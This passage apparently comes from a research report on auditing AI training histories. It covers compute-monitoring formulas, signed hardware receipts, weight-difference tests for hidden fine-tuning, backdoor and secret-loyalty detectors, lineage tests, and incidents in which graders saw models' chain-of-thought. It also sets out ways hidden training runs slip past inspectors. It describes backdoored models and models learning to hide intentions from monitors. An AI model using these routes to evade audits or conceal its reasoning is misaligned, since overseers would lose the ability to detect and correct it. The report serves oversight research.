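s ≥ [ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − (H ÷ aTC) × (1 − e^(−f × Tₘ)))] × (Tₘ ÷ T)

Here p is the desired chance of catching a forbidden run, H is the compute limit in FLOP, and a is the FLOP one chip can perform in a day. T is the length of the run in days, C is the number of chips the developer owns, f is the average number of snapshots per chip per day, and Tₘ is the number of days between rounds of inspection.

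Suppose the limit is 10²⁵ FLOP, and a developer with 100,000 H100 chips spreads a forbidden run over a year. Shavit assumes that each chip performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and takes a snapshot every ten days on average. Inspectors visit every 30 days and want a 90% chance of detecting the run.

- The run needs 10²⁵ ÷ (8.64 × 10¹⁹ × 365) ≈ 317 chips, or 0.317% of the total.
- After 30 days, each of these has a 1 − e⁻³ ≈ 95% chance of holding a snapshot.
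- A randomly chosen chip therefore has about a 0.301% chance of providing evidence.
- Inspectors need ln(0.1) ÷ ln(1 − 0.00301) ≈ 760 inspections over the year, or about 63 in each round.

A snapshot taken before the run passed the limit wouldn't prove a violation, so the formula guarantees this success rate only for runs of at least twice the limit. Shavit estimates that about 232 inspectors could watch 10 million chips worldwide for runs of roughly this size, compared with the 280 inspectors the IAEA had in 2021.

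### Why a short run usually escapes

As Shavit acknowledges, the system doesn't cover small-scale training. A small run may produce no snapshots, since the expected number is only 0.1 for every 24 GPU-hours, however many chips share the work. If a run is expected to produce m snapshots, the chance of at least one is 1 − e⁻ᵐ. The last column below assumes that inspectors then examine 63 of the developer's 100,000 chips.

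| Hidden run | GPU-hours | Expected snapshots | Chance of at least one | Chance that one round of inspections finds one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million tokens on a 405-billion-parameter model | 17 | 0.07 | 7% | 0.004% |
| 69 million tokens on the same model | 116 | 0.48 | 38% | 0.03% |
| The job in the subsidiary's cloud account | 1,280 | 5.3 | 99.5% | 0.3% |

The subsidiary's job would almost certainly leave a snapshot, but inspectors would probably never see it. If every chip sent its hashes to a central server instead, the developer would have to account for all of them, and the chance of finding evidence would rise towards the figures in the fourth column. The system could then catch some runs smaller than those it was built for. But inspectors would need a strict comparison, because a short fine-tuning run changes the weights only slightly.

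More frequent snapshots would help, but they slow down training. Each chip would need to take about 4.3 snapshots a day to give a 95% chance of catching the 17-hour run. Chips in a large run work in step, so when one pauses, the others may have to wait. On 16,384 chips, snapshots at that rate would interrupt the run every 1.2 seconds, compared with every 53 seconds at Shavit's rate.

### Signed receipts for computation

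*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a continuous record instead of occasional snapshots. The design, called FlexHEG, places a small second processor beside each AI chip, inside an enclosure that erases its secret keys if anyone tries to open it. This processor monitors the data and instructions entering and leaving the chip. When the chip sends a result to another chip, the processor attaches a signed receipt for the computation that produced it. The receipt can also include hashes of the training data.

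An auditor can find how much computation produced a model by following the receipts back to the random starting weights and adding up the computation they record. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) explains how to avoid counting the same work twice. Suppose one chip performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to another, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If the first chip added the incoming total of 3,000 to its own 2,000, it would report 5,000 instead of 3,000. Each chip therefore keeps a separate count for every chip that contributed, and replaces a count when it receives a newer one. A list covering a million chips would take up only about 30 megabytes.

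Suppose the model in the running example was the size of Llama 3.1 405B and all its training took place on FlexHEG chips. The receipts might look like this, with an invented figure for reinforcement learning:

| Result | Starting weights in the receipt | FLOP | In the declaration? |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | Random | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| S | P | 5.1 × 10²¹ | Yes |
| X | S | 1.8 × 10²¹ | No |
| R | X | 1.0 × 10²³ | Yes, but with S as the starting point |

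The hidden job accounts for about 0.005% of the total, so an auditor would miss it in the sum but spot it immediately in the individual receipts. To protect trade secrets, Petrie and colleagues would like developers to be able to share only a summary, such as proof that a model took less than a certain amount of compute. That would be enough to enforce a limit on large runs, but an auditor looking for a small stage would need the individual receipts.

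If X had come from chips without these processors, it would have entered the FlexHEG cluster as outside data. Petrie and Aarne anticipate a similar problem called laundering, where a developer presents the results of earlier computation as ordinary input. In their design, the processor logs the hash and size of outside data, and an auditor can ask where it came from. A full copy of X would be hard to overlook, but the auditor might miss an adapter, and so should ask about small inputs too.

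The receipts don't cover training done after the weights leave the FlexHEG chips. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that someone could then fine-tune the model elsewhere, but they doubt that this would take its capabilities far beyond an agreed limit. A secret loyalty doesn't require greater capabilities, so this gap matters more to an auditor looking for secret loyalties. To close it, the auditor would have to confirm that the model customers use matches the last receipt.

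### What current chips can sign

The closest equivalent in commercial hardware is confidential computing, which lets customers process sensitive data on a cloud provider's machines with less need to trust the provider. The customer's program runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected area that other software on the machine can't read or alter. The hardware hashes the software loaded at the start and signs the hash with a key stored in the chip. Outsiders can check the signature through a process called remote attestation. On NVIDIA's AI chips, attestation also depends on a trusted environment in the server's main processor, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025).

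An auditor of a training run also needs to know what the program loaded after it started. Petrie and Aarne describe work on this by the companies EQTY Lab and Mithril Security. In EQTY Lab's approach, keys in the hardware sign a record of the initial software and a temporary key. The temporary key then signs all the code and data loaded for training. If the developer provides complete logs of that code and data, the auditor can check that the declared software ran on them.

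Such a record would make the lineage graph more reliable, because an engineer could no longer secretly alter job 131 to log a false starting checkpoint. The auditor could read the program's code, confirm that this exact program had run, and then trust the hash it recorded.

But attestation can't show that the program was harmless, or that no other job contributed to the model. As Petrie and Aarne point out, a developer can still run different software without these protections. The signed record is therefore much better evidence that a declared run was described accurately than that every run was declared.

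The protection also has technical gaps. An H100 doesn't encrypt its main memory or its direct links to other chips, while the newer B100 encrypts both, according to *Confidential LLM Inference*. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) examined the B300, a more recent chip that can be used in protected groups of up to eight. A customer can verify that the chips are in confidential mode and ready for use, but the signed evidence doesn't yet cover the software that manages the links between them or the routes that software has set up.

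As of April 2025, NVIDIA didn't claim that its system could withstand sophisticated physical tampering, according to Petrie and Aarne. They add that researchers sometimes find serious flaws in trusted execution environments that attackers can exploit without touching the machine. Attestation is therefore a more convincing safeguard against an engineer with only remote access than against leaders who own the data centre.

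The slowdown depends mainly on how much data has to move. On H100-generation chips, inference that consists mostly of calculation runs at close to normal speed, while work with many transfers slows down, according to *The Serialized Bridge*. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all the traffic on an H100's direct links would take about 3% of its computing power. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) measured training as well as inference, but on a single server with eight chips. It didn't measure the time needed for attestation or for transfers between servers, so the slowdown for a training run on thousands of chips remains unclear.

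### Telling training from inference

Some other methods don't need new chips, such as the register of workloads that Scher and Thiergart propose for compute accounting. The register would include a transcript of each training run. Recomputation makes it harder to check. In their example, a developer declares a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, but the chips perform 1.5 × 10²⁵. The difference is more than 200,000 times the compute of the 17-hour hidden run.

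Inspectors could also try to show that chips were running models for customers rather than training them. The two kinds of work often use power, memory and network links differently, and outside sensors can measure some of this. But Scher and Thiergart expect that a well-funded developer could disguise training at an extra cost of perhaps 20%. That would be expensive for a large run but would add only a few GPU-hours to a short fine-tuning job.

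In a more reliable version, an inspector first gets temporary access to the code, confirms that the chips are doing approved inference, and records the power use and network traffic this produces. If later readings differ from that pattern, the inspector looks at the code again. In the running example, the auditor could use this method to notice if some of the 14,000 chips that serve customers switched to other work. Scher and Thiergart are unsure how stable these patterns would be over time.

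They are more optimistic about restricting the network. An operator would divide its chips into pods of perhaps 128, with fast links inside each pod and slow ones to the rest of the data centre. The slow links could carry text to and from customers, but not the constant updates that chips exchange in a large training run. Inspectors could check the wiring without seeing any code. But a hidden fine-tuning run might still fit inside one pod, since fine-tuning even Llama 3.1 405B could take as few as 61 chips.

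### Chips without a trustworthy record

The table shows how far each mechanism had come by October 2026, according to public sources. Scher and Thiergart estimated the development times in 2024.

| Mechanism | Status | Use with chips already sold |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation within one server | In commercial use | H100s and some later chips, if the operator turns it on |
| Signed record of a whole training run | Companies were developing it in 2025 | The same chips |
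| Register of workloads | Feasible with existing technology in under a year | Any chip the developer lists |
| Power and network patterns | Proposal; under two years | Any chip that inspectors can measure |
| Pods with restricted links | Design that uses existing equipment; under a year | Any data centre that inspectors can visit |
| Weight snapshots | Design | Only chips with suitable security features |
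| FlexHEG receipts | Design, with a prototype that measures power; two to five years | Possibly, with added hardware |
| Worldwide chip directory | Design | Some chips may be impossible to locate |

Attestation is the only hardware mechanism in the table that an auditor could use straight away. Microsoft and Google offered H100s with confidential computing in 2025, according to *Confidential LLM Inference*. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) tested two language models on such a GPU in the cloud.

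The other hardware would take years to spread. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in FlexHEG processors would displace older chips in frontier development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer began serious work on them. If that work began in October 2026, this would happen between mid-2030 and late 2034. Scher and Thiergart think developers could design and test a version that sits beside existing chips in less than two years.

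Even then, old chips would remain a problem, because chips that are too slow for large frontier runs would still be fast enough for a short fine-tuning job. By 2023, manufacturers had sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the security features that Shavit's system needs. Shavit would also exempt some chips used for education, small research projects and work unrelated to AI. Someone hiding a job could choose to run it on chips that keep no records, so even if 90% of chips keep records, an auditor can't assume a 90% chance that one of them recorded the hidden job.

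A stricter rule for the release path would avoid the need to monitor every chip. The rule would require signed records linking each model back to its random starting weights, and an outsider would check the signatures if the company's leaders were under suspicion.

The rule can't cover past training, because a chip can't produce a trustworthy record of training it didn't log at the time. A developer that adopted the rule in 2027 would have to retrain from scratch any model it had started earlier, or accept a gap in the record. To learn about training in that gap, an auditor would need other evidence, including anything it could infer from the weights.

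## Do the weights themselves show an undeclared training stage?

The weights often show an undeclared training stage if the auditor also has a checkpoint from just before it. Comparing that checkpoint with the later weights shows how far the weights moved and sometimes what the training was about. An auditor who has only the final model can learn much less.

If job 131 in the running example had falsely logged S as its starting checkpoint instead of X, the weights of S and R could still have contradicted the log.

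### How far a declared run can move the weights

Many developers train with Adam or a close relative of it, an optimiser that scales its updates so that a weight rarely moves by much more than the learning rate in one step. Over a whole run, a weight's total movement is therefore at most about the sum of the learning rates:

|Δw| ≲ η₁ + η₂ + … + η_T

Here Δw is the change in one weight, ηₜ is the learning rate at step t, and T is the number of steps. Most weights move much less than this limit because successive updates partly cancel. The limit is a rule of thumb, since an unusually large gradient can push an update past the learning rate, and many developers also shrink the weights slightly at each step. Other optimisers need a different rule.

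Suppose the declared reinforcement learning took 200 steps at a constant learning rate of 0.0000005. It could then have moved a weight by about 200 × 0.0000005 = 0.0001. Suppose the hidden job used the settings that Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) used to fine-tune a small model in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*: 2,400 conversations, three passes, 32 conversations per step and a peak learning rate of 0.00002. That makes 225 steps. The learning rate rose at the start and then fell, averaging about half its peak, so the job could have moved a weight by about 225 × 0.00001 = 0.00225.

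The auditor subtracts one checkpoint from the other and computes the typical change per weight (the root mean square). The measurements below are invented.

| Checkpoints compared | Declared training between them | Largest plausible change | Typical change measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| P and S | 2,000 steps of fine-tuning, average learning rate 0.000005 | 0.01 | 0.0008 |
| S and R | 200 steps of reinforcement learning | 0.0001 | 0.0003 |
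| X and R | The same 200 steps, if they started from X | 0.0001 | 0.00003 |

Between S and R, the typical weight moved three times as far as the declared run could have moved it. Either the declared settings are wrong or something else changed the weights. If the auditor finds X, the third row shows that the declared run could easily have led from X to R.

A longer declared run would have hidden the gap. With 2,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the limit would be 0.001, and a change of 0.0003 would be within it. The auditor can avoid this problem by comparing S with the first checkpoint saved during reinforcement learning. If that checkpoint was saved after 20 steps, the limit is 0.00001, and a change of 0.0003 is 30 times the limit, however long the run continued.

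This needs precise copies of the weights. Developers often release weights in BF16, a 16-bit format in which values near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart. Rounding would usually erase a change of 0.00003 to a weight of that size. A checkpoint from which training can resume usually holds 32-bit weights, which are precise enough.

### The direction and rank of the change

Two changes of the same size can point in different directions, so the auditor can also replay some of the declared training from S and measure the cosine between the replayed change and the recorded one. The cosine is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Fine-tuning runs on different data tend to move the weights in nearly unrelated directions (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026, *modelDNA*). If the hidden stage caused most of the movement between S and R, even a perfect replay of the declared reinforcement learning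 would have a cosine of only about 0.1 with the total change. A run with no hidden stage should have a much higher cosine, though rounding differences between the original and the replay may keep it below 1.

The rank of a change is the number of independent patterns in it. For one table of weights, the auditor can separate these patterns with a singular value decomposition:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

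ΔW is the difference between the two versions of the table. In each term, v is a pattern of inputs, u is the direction the table's output shifts when that pattern occurs, and σ is the strength of the effect. An adapter made of two 4,096-by-16 tables can contribute at most 16 terms, whereas ordinary fine-tuning of a 4,096-by-4,096 table can contribute thousands. If a developer declares ordinary fine-tuning and the auditor finds 16 strong terms and otherwise only rounding noise, someone has probably merged an adapter into the weights. Later training of all the weights would add many more terms and make the adapter harder to detect.

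A change could also come from averaging several checkpoints. If the auditor has the likely ingredients but no recipe, Bin Adil and Aamir's method can estimate it. They look for proportions that add up to one and best reproduce the merged model:

y − x₀ ≈ β₁(x₁ − x₀) + β₂(x₂ − x₀) + …

Here y is a sample of the merged model's weights, x₀ is a shared base model, and x₁, x₂ and so on are the other models in the merge. Fine-tuned versions of one model are almost identical, so the calculation subtracts the base to work with their differences. For one merge with a published recipe, the method recovered the proportions to within 0.011.

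Merges are harder to detect if someone trained the model afterwards. Bin Adil and Aamir measure how much better a mixture of models fits than the best single model. An exact merge scores close to 1 and a merge with later fine-tuning scores about 0.4, but an ordinary fine-tuned model that nobody merged can score 0.25. They report a merge only when the score is at least 0.30. An auditor could therefore mistake a hidden fine-tuning stage for a merge, or the reverse, when the score is near that threshold.

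### What narrow training leaves behind

The size of a change shows that something happened, and to find out what, the auditor can compare how the two versions process the same text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) did this in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* for models fine-tuned on a single subject. They ran each model, before and after fine-tuning, on 10,000 texts unrelated to that subject. They recorded the activations (the numbers that one layer passes to the next) in the middle of the network for the first five tokens of each text, then subtracted one version's average from the other's.

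They then translated this difference into the words that the model associates with it. They also added a strengthened copy of the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it generated text. One of their models had acquired a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers, so a person reading the training data would have found no mention of cats. The translated words included "cat" and "kitty", and adding the strengthened copy made the model bring cats into a joke about a barista and a physicist.

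Minder and colleagues gave these clues to an AI agent built on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each of 33 fine-tuned models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, had learned. The agent could also ask both versions of each model a few questions. Twenty of the models had learned false facts, six had picked up broad misbehaviour from training on bad advice, six had learned to play a game with a secret word, and one had learned to express a love of cats.

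| What the agent had | Named the broad subject | Gave most of the details |
|---|---|---|
| Activation clues and 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| Activation clues only | 82% | 24% |
| 50 questions, no clues | 39% | 1% |

Every one of the 33 models had a narrow subject to find, so these figures contain no false-alarm rate.

The clues remained useful when Minder and colleagues compared the final model with a version several stages back, the base model from before any chat training. The agent did about as well for five of the false facts, on two families of model. An auditor who has P but not S could therefore still learn something.

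Mixing in ordinary text weakens the trace. The false-fact models had each trained on 40,000 documents, and adding a tenth as much ordinary text reduced the trace considerably. With equal amounts of both, the agents could no longer reliably name even the broad subject. The models also learned the false facts less well from the mixture, especially the smallest Llama model. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace.

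This is discouraging for an auditor looking for a loyalty, because Lamerton and Roger's diluted models still became loyal when trained on between 7 and 31 ordinary conversations for every poisoned one. The trace might have survived in those models, since they and their data differed from Minder and colleagues', but their share of ordinary data was far higher than the level at which the trace faded in the false-fact models.

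### Reading the weight changes

In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) decompose the difference between the weights of a fine-tuned model and those of its base. In every layer, they keep the 20 strongest output directions from each of two weight matrices. They then run ordinary conversations through the fine-tuned model and record the range of its activations along each direction. They flag any conversation whose activations fall outside these ranges.

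They tested this on models with backdoors that made them comply with harmful requests when a trigger appeared.

| How the backdoor got into the model | Triggered conversations flagged | False alarms on ordinary conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter, five kinds of trigger | 100% for four, 66.7% for the other | 0.20–0.42% |
| Fine-tuning of all the weights, three kinds | 93.3–100% | 0.56–0.60% |
| Reinforcement learning, one kind | 99.8% | 0.70% |

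Zhong and Raghunathan think the 66.7% result was low because that model's trigger words, such as "2024" and "OpenAI", also appeared in ordinary conversations. A model's loyalty to a politician could cause the same problem, because people often talk to chatbots about politics.

The method flags conversations rather than models, so it finds nothing if nobody tells the model anything that activates the loyalty. The method can still help an auditor check a declared list of datasets. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three public models and looked at which conversations scored highest along each direction. All three models had directions for writing prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. One of the models, OLMo, has public fine-tuning data, and about 0.1% of a sample of that data concerned Midjourney. Political content made up 1.7% to 3.7% of the sample, but no direction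 matched it. An auditor should ask about any strong direction that no declared dataset explains, but an auditor who finds none learns little about what the model trained on.

Petrowitsch and colleagues translate the directions of the weight change into words, so they don't need conversations with the model. They trained five backdoors into a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5. One model brought up whales whenever a user mentioned classical music, and another took a negative view of Elon Musk. In 11 of 12 cases, which included variants designed to be harder to detect, their best method ranked a word that named the hidden behaviour in the top ten of about 72,600. But they already knew which word to look for, and a real auditor would have to notice "whale" in a list that also contained "the" and "for". None of the methods they compared worked against every kind of evasion they tried.

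Their most useful addition is a set of control models trained on the same prompts with normal answers. For the backdoor that stopped a model from refusing harmful requests, words such as "sorry" and "illegal" stood out in the weight changes of both the backdoored model and its control. The method had detected training on refusals, whether or not the model had a backdoor. This would be a false alarm in a search for backdoors, but a success in a process audit if the developer hadn't declared the training.

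### An auditing agent that can read the dataset

These methods leave the auditor to decide whether a change is harmful. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, gave that decision to an AI agent. The agent is meant for a company that lets customers fine-tune its models and wants to catch those who do so to remove the safeguards. It was built on Claude Sonnet 4, received the customer's dataset, and could query the model as it was before and after fine-tuning. It then rated the job's risk from 0 to 10.

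Egler and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI models with eight attacks from earlier research. Two paired harmless-looking examples with an instruction that later unlocked harmful answers, and two taught the model to converse in a secret code. Another used an otherwise ordinary dataset in which 1% of the examples were harmful. Two used insecure code, one of them with a trigger, and the last used number sequences generated by a misaligned model. An ordinary content filter flagged none of the datasets. The five benign fine-tuning jobs included general instruction-following, protein research and the Kashmiri language.

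The agent audited each of the 13 models 20 times with each set of tools. The table shows how many audits of the harmful models the agent got right at a threshold that allowed a false alarm rate of 1%.

| What the agent could use | Attacks detected |
|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 1.4% |
| A standard test with harmful requests | 19.4% |
| The dataset | 23.1% |
| The dataset and questions to both models | 20.3% |
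| The dataset, questions, and a test adapted to the suspected attack | 47.7% |
| All of these, plus a summary of the whole dataset and the ability to run code | 56.2% |

The agent succeeded because the dataset showed it what to try. After reading a few coded examples, it could write a harmful request in the same code and see that only the fine-tuned model understood it. An auditor looking for an undeclared stage has no such dataset, and so has only the tools in the first two rows. The second tests whether a model will answer harmful requests, and a model with a narrow loyalty may refuse those as reliably as any other.

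The 1% also represents only one false alarm, since each set of tools had 100 benign audits, and these covered only five models. Some false alarms were arguably correct, because harmless fine-tuning can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards. With only the dataset and questions, a single agent detected 5.6% of the attacks, while a second agent that reviewed ten audit reports and could investigate further detected 49.4% without a false alarm.

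### Tests of descent

A developer may also misstate where the chain of checkpoints began, for example by claiming that a model started from random weights when it was built on someone else's model. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents ways to test whether two models come from the same random starting weights.

Each layer of a language model contains thousands of small computing units, in an arbitrary order set by the model's random starting weights. Training changes what the units do but doesn't rearrange them. The test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other. If the models are related, a unit tends to pair with the one in the same position, whereas the pairings between unrelated models are random. Zhu and colleagues use the pairings to calculate the probability that two independent models would match this closely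 by chance.

They tried the test on 21 models with Llama 2's design: 12 were fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 and nine had separate origins. It found all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible pairs. It worked even on a model that had trained on 750 billion further tokens, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2. A second version doesn't give exact probabilities, but it also works when a model's design has changed or someone has deliberately tried to disguise its origin.

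An auditor with many candidates also wants to know which one is the parent. Bin Adil and Aamir compared 15 public models with eight possible parents. They identified the right parent for all 13 models that had one in the list, and reported no false matches in the other 107 comparisons. When candidates are closely related, such as two versions of Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model, their tool sometimes can't tell them apart and reports a tie. It also can't identify a parent missing from its database, such as a developer's unreleased model.

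These tests are good at exposing a false starting point but poor at finding a missing intermediate stage. R descends from P whether or not X lies between them, so a positive result fits both the declared history and the true one. The tests also give the same result whichever model came first. In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) report a test that perfectly separated related from unrelated models in two sets of small networks, but they note that other records are needed to work out which model came first.

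*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) does recover the order in which models were fine-tuned from one another. Fine-tuning makes a model better at predicting its training examples, and models later fine-tuned from it inherit the improvement. If one model is better than another at exactly one task, it is probably the other's child. Across 25 small family trees, the method identified the right parent 74% of the time when the researchers had the training examples. Guessing would have been right about 17% of the time in a tree of seven models.

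But they assume that the auditor has every model in the tree and a list of every task. An auditor who applied the method to P, S and R, using the declared tasks, would probably conclude that S was R's parent, as the declaration falsely states. The method could not represent X, and nobody would have tested the models on the hidden job's data.

Comparing weights can also miss distillation, in which a developer trains a new model from random weights on the replies of an existing one. Thakur and Khoury's test counts such a student as unrelated to its teacher because it inherits none of the teacher's weights, though it may inherit some of the teacher's behaviour. *TokenPrint* (2026), which compares models' predictions on 250 inputs, can suggest relationships between models that share no weights, but an auditor would then have to investigate the suggested teacher by other means. *Blackbox Model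 Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) gives exact tests that need no access to the suspect model's weights. However, they need some of the suspected parent's training data in its original order, which a developer hiding that parent may not provide.

### From the audited weights to the model customers use

This work is wasted if customers use a different model from the one audited. If the developer publishes the weights, the auditor can check for this by comparing the hash of the downloaded file with that of the audited, signed checkpoint.

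Developers often compress a model before releasing it by storing each weight in fewer bits (quantisation). This changes the hash, so the auditor has to repeat the conversion before comparing the files. A similarity test is a poor substitute because a high score can't rule out a short extra stage of training. Bin Adil and Aamir found a similarity of 0.998 between a 4-bit copy of a Mistral model and the original, against 0.003 for an unrelated model. But fine-tuned versions of one base model also typically score at least 0.99 against each other.

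Most frontier models are available only through an API, so an auditor can't hash the weights and has to judge from the replies whether the audited model wrote them. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works when a provider secretly serves a compressed copy. They trained text classifiers to distinguish the replies of four models from those of their compressed copies, but accuracy stayed between about 49% and 52%, no better than chance. Asking a model what it was didn't help either, because replies rarely went beyond the name of the model family and its developer.

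A statistical comparison of the two sets of replies did little better. For the smaller models, it detected the substitution less than 20% of the time. It worked better on 70-billion-parameter models, but when only a fifth of the replies came from the compressed copy, detection fell to about 5%, the false-alarm rate set for the test. Honest providers may also fail such a test, because different software can produce noticeably different replies from the same weights.

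Some APIs also return the probability the model gave to each token, which allows a much more sensitive comparison. In March 2025, four of the 11 providers that Cai and colleagues surveyed returned no probabilities. Even with probabilities, the auditor has to send text on which the models' predictions differ. Lamerton and Roger's loyal models made almost the same predictions as the originals on ordinary chat, so an auditor who tested only ordinary chat could easily miss the swap.

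Cai and colleagues see more promise in trusted execution environments. The program that serves the model would hash the weights as it loads them, and the hardware would sign that hash along with the program's identity. A customer or auditor could then check both before sending any text. The program would have to include adapters in the hash, and every machine that answers customers would have to do the same, since a provider can send each request to a different one. All of this requires the provider's cooperation. When the suspect is a single engineer, that engineer's colleagues can simply hash the files on the serving machines.

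### With only the final checkpoint

An auditor may receive only R, because the developer deleted the earlier checkpoints or refuses to share them. Most of the comparisons then depend on whether a related model is public.

| Method | What it needs besides the final checkpoint | If the developer supplies nothing else |
|---|---|---|
| Size, direction and rank of the weight change | The previous checkpoint and the declared settings | Impossible |
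| Activation differences | An earlier version, even one from several stages back | Possible if the model grew from a public one |
| Monitoring along the directions of the weight change | An earlier version and ordinary conversations | Unreliable without a public base model |
| Egler and colleagues' agent | The dataset and the previous version | Impossible in the tested form |
| Tests of descent | A possible ancestor | Possible for public ancestors |
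| Hash comparison | The released file | Possible if the weights are public |

For the third row, Zhong and Raghunathan decomposed the fine-tuned weights themselves instead of their difference from the base model's weights. This detected every triggered conversation on some models but did little better than chance on others. An auditor without the base model wouldn't know whether the method worked on the model being audited.

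A frontier developer that trains from scratch has no public base model to compare its weights with, so it should keep a checkpoint from every boundary between stages. The 32-bit weights of a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B take up 1.6 terabytes. A dozen checkpoints would take about 20 terabytes, a tenth of the storage needed to replay job 117 on a model of that size.

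## What have real reconstructions found?

Several times between 2024 and 2026, people tried to work out what had happened while a company trained or tested an AI model. Anthropic and OpenAI each found a mistake in their own training. ByteDance accused an intern of sabotage. Outsiders disputed what a start-up had trained, and independent researchers read the logs of AI agents that had attacked another company. None of these inquiries established that a developer had deliberately hidden a training stage.

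### Reasoning that the graders shouldn't have seen

Many recent language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought (CoT), before they answer. Developers search it for signs that a model intends to misbehave. If a grader in reinforcement learning also reads the reasoning and penalizes anything that looks bad, the model may learn to stop writing about its intentions without giving them up. Anthropic and OpenAI both try to avoid this.

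Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) disclosed that a technical error had given reward code access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of the reinforcement-learning episodes (individual attempts at a task) for Claude Mythos Preview. The error affected tasks that used a computer's graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. The same error had affected the training of two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

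Anthropic had reviewed its training tasks beforehand for ways to earn a reward without doing the task, and for rewards that didn't match the instructions. It found numerous faults but acknowledges that it missed some. A grader that receives too much text is a different kind of fault, which a reviewer could miss while checking that the scores make sense.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a post from an AI safety research group, describes two other such incidents. Anthropic had earlier trained Claude Opus 4 with its reasoning exposed, apparently because it hadn't decided whether to avoid this. Redwood credits Anthropic and METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, with clearing up the confusion. A separate error exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of the samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near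 the end of training.

OpenAI built a system that automatically detects when a grader has had access to a model's reasoning, scanned earlier training runs with it, and found that this had happened by accident, according to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. The affected grader had scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts, although OpenAI's account did not make clear whether this was 1.5% of all the reinforcement learning or only of one part.

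Of the four cases, this scan comes closest to reconstructing a training history, because it established from records what a finished run had done. The model's behaviour had suggested the opposite. In its earlier post about Anthropic, Redwood Research had praised OpenAI for apparently not letting graders see the reasoning, and noted how readily OpenAI's models described their plans to misbehave.

### How much checking would have been enough?

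Redwood Research argues that someone who knew the graders shouldn't see the reasoning could have caught Anthropic's 8% error by reading 100 random examples of exactly what the graders received. The sampling formula used earlier for replay gives the chance that such a sample includes at least one affected example.

| Error | Share of training affected | Chance that 100 random examples include it |
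|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, three kinds of task | 8% | Over 99.9% |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | 78% |
| Anthropic, earlier error in Opus 4.6 | Under 0.01% | Under 1% |

The reader would need about 200 examples for a 95% chance of finding OpenAI's error, and about 30,000 or more for the same chance of finding the smallest of the three errors. Redwood suggests concentrating some of the checks on the parts of training with the most influence, such as the end.

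Software can also test this more directly by changing only the reasoning in a recorded attempt and grading the attempt again. If the score changes by more than the grader's ordinary variation, the grader must be using the reasoning. An auditor could test for other undeclared influences in the same way, for example by changing a politician's name in a reply and checking whether the score changes.

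Redwood estimates that one person could have noticed the 8% error in a few hours, and that a fairly reliable process for preventing it would have taken about two weeks of work. Its explanation for the error, which it calls wild speculation, is that many groups inside Anthropic were building training tasks in parallel and nobody was responsible for checking all of them.

### What outsiders could say about the damage

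Finding the error didn't show what the models had learned from it. Anthropic says it is uncertain how much the exposure affected Mythos Preview's reasoning, but considers it plausible that it had some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets. SHADE-Arena tests whether a model can complete a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. On attempts with long reasoning, Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time, compared with about 0% for earlier models. But Mythos Preview was also much more capable than those models, so the increase can't be attributed to the error.

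OpenAI investigated further and found that letting the grader see the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on the scores. A measure of how well monitors could use the model's reasoning also stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and got the same result, but it didn't do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI that the damage was probably small. Its reviewer said the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the error had raised, and put the chance that the models had learned to suppress signs of dangerous goals at perhaps 3%. Some doubt remains because the training run was so large. Redwood guesses it might have involved ten trillion tokens. The measurements couldn't rule out that the reasoning had changed 1% of the affected grader's scores, in which case about 1.5 billion tokens of training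 could have pushed the model to alter its reasoning.

The reviewer discussed an early draft with OpenAI's staff. OpenAI added answers to his most important questions but withheld the amount of compute used for reinforcement learning because it was commercially sensitive. It also gave some assurances without sharing the evidence for them. The reviewer found the analysis reasonable if he trusted OpenAI to have chosen its evidence fairly, and "absolutely not convincing" if he assumed it had not. An auditor who suspects a company's leaders has to assume the evidence was not chosen fairly.

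Anthropic has given outside reviewers access to material that it withholds from the public. METR (2025) reviewed one of Anthropic's earlier risk reports and judged that the redactions in the public version were justified on balance. Outside reviewers can correct a company's reasoning and sometimes its facts, as with Opus 4, but they still depend on the company to find the relevant records.

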